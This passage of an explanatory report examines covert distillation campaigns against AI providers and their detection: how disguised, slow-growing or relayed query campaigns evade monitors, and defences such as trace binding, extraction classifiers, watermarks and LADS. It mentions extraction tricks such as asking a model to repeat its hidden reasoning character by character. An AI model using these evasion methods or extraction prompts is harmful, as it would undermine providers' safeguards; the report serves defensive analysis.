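|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 10.4 | about 42 | every week |
| Half ordinary prompts | 7.6 | about 30 | in about half of weeks |
| Problems reworded to resemble users' messages | 4.4 | about 18 | almost never |
| Real users' prompts, half about mathematics | 2.2 | about 9 | almost never |

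The best campaign that evaded every detector therefore kept 42% of the open campaign's gain. Mixing in ordinary prompts reduced the gain less, but only because half of the queries were still useful for training the student. A mixed campaign improved the student about as much as an unmixed campaign half its size.

The hidden campaigns were short of suitable prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker's query budget, the number of requests it can make, from its data budget, the number of different prompts it has. Extra accounts increase only the query budget. In Khilar's experiment, 395 of 5,000 reworded problems passed as real users' messages, and the campaign that gained 4.4 points used the equivalent of about 151 different prompts. When Khilar enlarged the campaign that used real users' prompts to 10,000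 queries, it had to reuse prompts, and the gain fell from 2.2 points to 1.5.

These results are only a rough guide to how much a campaign gives up to avoid detection, because they come from one very small student, one benchmark, two training runs and recorded answers instead of a live teacher. The two least detectable campaigns differ by about nine problems. The model that reworded the problems had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might have produced many more convincing prompts.

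The film-review test in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* offers some support from a different task. When the operator chose prompts closer to ordinary traffic, the student agreed with the teacher on about 70% of reviews instead of 78%.

### When hiding costs nothing

Disguising the prompts did not measurably reduce the gain for Khilar's slightly larger student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which only had to learn the format of the answers. It gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts, and the same amount when half of the prompts were ordinary. It gained 9.3 points from prompts chosen to look natural, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Fifty accounts could collect 100 answers with two requests each, so a provider would have almost nothing to detect.

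Two other studies help explain why the two students differed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a model trained on reasoning traces from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 with its base model. The trained model solved more problems even when both had many attempts at each, so distillation had extended what it could do. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) trained a small model to copy a way of reasoning without giving it any new knowledge. The model's accuracy on a set of harder math problems rose from 60% to 68%, but the range of problems it could solve at all didn't grow.

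The comparison model in that study, which probably did gain new knowledge, was trained on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. At 1,640 queries a week, a campaign would need more than nine years to collect that many. An operator who wants to copy a style of reasoning may therefore be able to avoid detection by keeping the campaign small, while one who wants to transfer a large body of new knowledge needs much more traffic or much more time.

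### What the student knows by the first alarm

The operator keeps any answers collected before an alarm, so Khilar estimated how much SmolLM2-360M would have learned by the median time of the first alarm. The table uses the later weeks of data, which Khilar hadn't used to design the monitor. The weekly rule allows false alarms in about 1% of weeks. The strict rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the provider watches.

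| Campaign | Version of the monitor | Alarm under the weekly rule | Alarm under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | plain | week 1, 8.8 points | week 3, 12.7 points |
| Mathematics problems only | hollowed | week 1, 8.8 points | not tested |
| Half ordinary prompts | plain | none in 16 weeks | none in 16 weeks |
| Half ordinary prompts | hollowed | week 1, 5.6 points | not tested |

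Even when the alarm came in the first week, the student had already gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 queries. The student learns the most from the first examples, so early detection prevents a smaller share of the gain than of the queries.

The strict rule takes longer because the provider doesn't know what a campaign's scores look like. It can only rank each week's score among past scores and convert the rank into evidence. With 320 past windows for comparison, one week can contribute at most 2.24 units of evidence. Two weeks can contribute at most 4.48, just short of the 4.6 required, so even the most conspicuous campaign takes three weeks to detect.

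A provider might also catch a well-hidden campaign by adding up its scores over several weeks. Under the hollowed version, the campaign of real users' prompts outscored an ordinary window 97% of the time, but random real prompts did so 88% of the time. Khilar didn't test the hollowed version under the strict rule and considers its detection time the study's most important missing measurement.

Weekly windows would be too slow for the largest disclosed campaigns. Alibaba's campaign would have sent about 20 million requests before the first weekly window closed if it had kept up the rate of its busiest day. But large campaigns also produce evidence faster, so a provider could use windows of an hour or a day.

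### When the campaign becomes part of the baseline

These detection times assume a clean record of ordinary traffic. A campaign that grows slowly contaminates that record, which reduces the divergence D. If D fell from 0.5 to 0.05, detection in the earlier example would take 92 weeks instead of nine.

A campaign that grows slowly also raises the alarm threshold, which Khilar set at the 99th percentile of past scores. Once more than 1% of past windows contain high-scoring campaign activity, the campaign's own scores determine the threshold, so a long history gives little protection.

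Slow growth cut the hollowed version's detection rate from 98% to 32%. It also cut the rate from 89% to zero for the version that examines up to 20 groups, which was the most promising one for large populations. Khilar considers slow growth the most serious threat to every detector in the study.

The maximum mean discrepancy test fails if its reference pool contains too many campaign queries. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, when the pool was 10% campaign queries, the test flagged 94% of innocent windows and none of the windows that were also 10% campaign queries.

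A provider can only keep an old reference or build a new one from customers it trusts, and those customers, such as large companies with long contracts, may use the model differently from everyone else. The US agencies date the Chinese campaigns to at least late 2024, so a provider that started monitoring in 2026 may have no recent history it can be sure is clean.

### Why relays are the hardest case

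A relay doesn't run out of convincing prompts, because its customers keep writing them. If 1.48% of the 12.1 million exchanges that DeepSeek forwarded in two weeks had concerned the mathematics in Khilar's example, DeepSeek would have collected about 179,000 useful answers. The square-root law wouldn't have limited this number, because it applies only to useful queries beyond the ordinary share.

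Steganography has a similar exception. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) notes that someone with a good enough model of genuine files can hide messages at a constant rate and so escape the square-root law. A relay doesn't need a model of ordinary users, because it forwards requests from real ones.

If the relay's accounts send exactly the same mix of requests as innocent accounts, D is zero, so it may never be possible to tell the two apart from prompts alone. Khilar didn't simulate relays and calls simulating them the most important experiment still to do.

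The operator of a relay has less control over what the student learns, because customers choose the subjects. The operator can regain some control by forwarding only the relevant requests, but this may expose the relay. DeepSeek, for example, selected requests from coding tools. Accounts that send only such requests might stand out in a chatbot's logs, but probably not on an API where thousands of software companies send the same kind of traffic.

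## What do providers deploy now, and how well does it work?

Anthropic has published the most detailed description of defences in use. On 12 October 2026, it reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest from Claude by about 90% to 99%. Most of these methods examine single requests or stop one account from using another's transcripts, so they work even if Anthropic can't tell which accounts belong to the same campaign. Researchers have also proposed ways to make divided queries less useful to an operator, but have tested these only in experiments.

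### Tying reasoning to the account that requested it

The new defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The API encrypts each trace, so customers can't read it. Their software can still store the encrypted text and send it back with the next request, which lets Claude continue from its earlier reasoning.

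A distiller can still send an encrypted trace back and try to make Claude reveal what it contains. Anthropic therefore checks which account the trace came from. If that account isn't linked to the one making the request, the API drops the trace and continues without an error message. Accounts in the same organisation on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud count as linked. If Anthropic bans an account after its operator has saved 10,000 transcripts, the operator can no longer use a new account to extract the reasoning from them.

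A provider usually has to connect accounts that the operator has kept apart to find a campaign. Here, the provider treats accounts as unrelated until a record connects them, so an operator who keeps them apart can't use one account's traces on another. If the operator registered them all under one organisation, Anthropic could ban them together.

Anthropic prevents new accounts from editing the earlier context Claude works from, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

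### Recognising extraction attempts one at a time

A classifier blocks requests that try to extract a model's reasoning. CNN Chile describes attempts as simple as an instruction to repeat the reasoning character by character. It also describes one laboratory's test of 12,000 requests, each with a different trick.

The classifier looks for attempts to extract text that Anthropic has deliberately hidden, so an operator doesn't make a trick harder to recognise by sending it from another account. The image detector that Atli and colleagues built in 2019 had the same advantage, but it needed a model with a narrow purpose. Claude is a general-purpose model, but requests for the hidden text still stand out because few customers need it. A request to solve an algebra problem gives a classifier much less evidence of distillation.

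The distillation classifier may work like the two-stage system that Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes for blocking jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). In that system, a probe that takes little compute examines the model's internal activations in every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which checks both the prompt and the answer. The whole system adds only about 1% to the compute used.

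### Bans, caps and charges

If a customer keeps trying to extract reasoning, Anthropic tightens its usage limits or bans the account, sometimes in less than two hours. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, about 860 exchanges per account, an account would send about 72 requests in two hours. If each account lasted that long, an operator who wanted a million answers would need about 14,000 accounts. The operator could use fewer accounts by sending requests faster, but those accounts would be more conspicuous.

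A provider also can't ban an account quickly unless something exposes it. An account that sends six ordinary requests a day, like those in Moonshot's relay, may never trigger the classifier.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where it measures a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At five cents per request, the price assumed earlier for a campaign, the 12,000-request test would cost $600, a trivial sum for a laboratory. A million blocked requests would cost $50,000 and return nothing. An operator can get around a usage cap by adding accounts, but not this charge. The charge deters less if someone else pays it, though, and CNN Chile reports that the proxy networks use stolen payment methods.

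### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic told reporters that the "number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had fallen 10- to 100-fold, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That is a drop of 90–99%, so it is probably the same measurement as the 90–99% reduction in harvested data. If so, the reduction covers only reasoning tokens, and distillers could still be collecting as many ordinary answers as before.

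Anthropic made the measurement itself and can count only the extraction it recognises. For example, if its count fell from 100 million reasoning tokens a day to 5 million, it would report a 95% reduction. But if distillers also extracted 20 million tokens a day unnoticed, both before and after, the true reduction would be from 120 million to 25 million, or 79%.

Some distillation may also have moved to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable 5 while developing its GLM-5.3 model, found that the safeguards degraded its attacks, and switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model. A large reduction in distillation of one model therefore doesn't mean the distiller obtained correspondingly less data overall.

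Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the defences, and it expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that distillation is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

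The false-positive rate of less than 0.1% appears to be the share of legitimate requests that the filters block. At that rate, a company that sends a million legitimate requests a month would have fewer than 1,000 of them blocked. But the errors probably aren't spread evenly, and a researcher who studies how models reason could have a much larger share blocked. The rate also doesn't show what share of the blocked requests were legitimate, because that depends on how common extraction attempts are.

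Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Klein says some organisations, including Moonshot, create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. A high number of bans could mean that the defences work well or that operators replace accounts easily.

### Costs to honest developers

The defences also inconvenience legitimate customers. Some developers had to update their software to work with the new rules. If a programmer switches from a personal account to an unlinked work account during a Claude Code session, the next response is slower and uses more tokens because Claude has lost its earlier reasoning.

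Anthropic may also charge a customer for a legitimate request that it blocked by mistake, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. At five cents each, 1,000 such requests would cost $50, but for a product that depends on the API, the missing answers would probably matter more.

Anthropic bears some of the cost too. It says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

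### What other providers have disclosed

Google and OpenAI have disclosed less about how well their defences work. The cases they made public show that both companies can detect some campaigns, but not how many they miss.

Cloud platforms contribute at least indirectly to Anthropic's defences, because the check on reasoning traces uses the organisations that customers have registered with AWS and Google Cloud. Anthropic wants other developers and platforms to do more.

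### Marks that a student inherits

A provider can watermark its answers so that a student model trained on them inherits the watermark, no matter which accounts collected them. *DAWN* (Szyller et al., 2019) is an early example for image classifiers.

DAWN uses a secret key to calculate a code for each image. The first half of the code determines whether the API returns a wrong category, and the second half determines which one. DAWN changes fewer than 0.5% of answers, and the same image always gets the same answer, no matter who sends it. A model trained on these answers learns the mistakes too. The provider can later send those images to a suspected copy and count how often it repeats the mistakes.

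Suppose 50 accounts each send 2,000 different images and DAWN changes 0.5% of the answers. Each account receives only about 10 wrong answers, but the student trains on all 500. Szyller and colleagues also designed the watermark to identify the client whose queries trained the student. In principle, a provider could therefore use the student's mistakes to link the colluding accounts after the student is released.

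DAWN marked every copy made by two known attacks and reduced the service's accuracy by 0.03% to 0.5%. But the wrong answers it uses to mark copies go to honest customers too. At a rate of 0.5%, a company that classifies a million images would get 5,000 wrong answers. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the right answers, but a distiller that collects mathematics problems with known solutions could discard the wrong answers. The provider can't check for the mark in a copy that its owner keeps private.

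A language model can carry a subtler mark in its choice of words. A secret rule designates some tokens as "green", and the model chooses these slightly more often. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether a student inherits this preference, in a scenario where someone had stolen the teacher's parameters. The marked teacher wrote 512-token continuations of 40,000 short passages from web pages, and a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters trained on them. The student inherited the mark. However, the test also flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%, which would raise an innocent developer's risk of being accused.

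Whether a mark survives depends on what the student learns to reproduce, as *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) explains. If the provider marked only the reasoning, for example, a student trained on the final answers might not inherit the mark. A distiller can also train the student further on unmarked text, a case that *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, tried to recognise distilled models without any mark. They trained some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2%, but the study was preliminary and used one small teacher and one type of student.

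All these methods identify a student model only after its developer has trained it, though they may still help a provider prove a case in court or trace the accounts involved.

### Giving different accounts the same randomness

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, LADS, that makes the answers a distiller collects less useful without changing their quality. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give many different answers to one question, and a distiller benefits from this variety. LADS reduces the variety between accounts but not within an account.

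LADS sorts queries by meaning into groups called buckets and counts how many queries each account has sent to each bucket. The bucket and the count determine the random numbers the model uses. An account's second question in a bucket gets different random numbers from its first, so a user with one account notices no difference. But every account's first question in that bucket gets the same random numbers. If 50 colluding accounts each ask a version of one question as their first in the bucket, they tend to receive similar answers instead of 50 independent ones.

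In the simplest case, the model produces outputs without any prompt. If K accounts request T outputs each, LADS gives them only T different outputs in total instead of KT. The theoretical upper limit on the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, LADS makes that limit about seven times higher. With prompts that fall into N buckets, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT) and also includes an error term for differences within each bucket. LADS therefore helps most when a campaign uses many more accounts than buckets.

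Diao and colleagues tested LADS by training small language models on answers from a much larger one. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems (GSM8K and MATH) and one set of programming tasks (HumanEval).

| Benchmark and student | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
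| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The students still kept more than half of the gain, even though the test favored LADS. The test used ten wordings of every problem and about as many buckets as there were problems, so similar questions came up repeatedly. A distiller who sent a million different problems once each would get far fewer repeated answers. Diao and colleagues also switched off the teacher's thinking mode, so they didn't test whether LADS protects reasoning traces.

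Diao and colleagues tested LADS on image generation with 50 simulated accounts, and the result depended heavily on how closely the accounts' randomness matched. They scored how much the student's images differed from real ones, so a higher score is worse. The score was 8.5 without LADS and 29.8 with it when the accounts shared all their randomness and every query went to the correct bucket. With both settings lowered to 70%, the score was only 9.2.

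An operator who learned how the provider sorts queries could arrange them to avoid the overlap. LADS would also give less varied answers to academic groups that run large evaluations from several accounts. Diao and colleagues recommend offering such groups separate access without LADS, but the provider would then have to decide who qualifies.

### The agencies' three recommendations

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies detect distillation, change the answers they give suspected distillers, and share evidence with each other.

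Detection is the least controversial of these, but the usage patterns that the agencies list mostly expose accounts with heavy usage. Klein mentions another sign, a sudden surge of new accounts, which could help against campaigns that keep usage low on each account. A provider that relies on prompts alone may get too many false alarms. In one set of Khilar's tests with small campaigns in larger populations, thresholds that a provider could have set in advance had false alarm rates of 14% to 90%.

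The agencies want the altered answers to be subtle so that distillers gain less from them. An operator whose request is blocked knows to try another account, but may not notice a slightly worse answer and may use it as training data. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* reports that Anthropic had already introduced measures in February to make its outputs less useful for illicit training.

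But distillers check the quality of what they collect. The agencies report that Chinese companies use sophisticated evaluation systems to detect such countermeasures, and Zhipu changed models when it noticed that its attacks were working less well.

Innocent users are less likely to notice altered answers. A maths tutor whose request is blocked can complain, but one who receives a subtly wrong solution may pass it on to a student. In the earlier example where colluding accounts were rare, slightly more than half of the flagged accounts were innocent, so a provider that altered answers for every flagged account would mislead more innocent customers than distillers. If Anthropic had altered the answers it sent to Moonshot's relay, the errors would also have reached Kimi users who didn't know they were using Claude.

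A provider could limit the damage by altering only the reasoning and leaving the final answer correct. It could also alter answers only for accounts that staff have reviewed, but the time this takes would reduce some of the benefit.

Sharing evidence helps because distillers divide their work among companies. If one provider finds a stolen card in a campaign, another provider could use it to find several of the campaign's accounts on its own service. In Khilar's experiment, knowing 30% of a campaign's accounts was enough to find nearly all the others, which suggests that such a starting point could be valuable.

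However, the evidence may include customers' payment details, network addresses and prompts. After Anthropic explained in February how it had identified the laboratories, one user commented that the company seemed able to de-anonymise its customers fairly easily, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude*. Companies could exchange scrambled identifiers instead of names and card numbers, but a match would still reveal that the same customer uses both services.

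Sharing could also harm competition. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, so a shared list of offenders could help the largest developers jointly shut out a new rival. An independent body could require evidence of a covert campaign before adding anyone to the list, and it could also hear appeals. Without such checks, a start-up that one company banned by mistake could lose access to every leading model.
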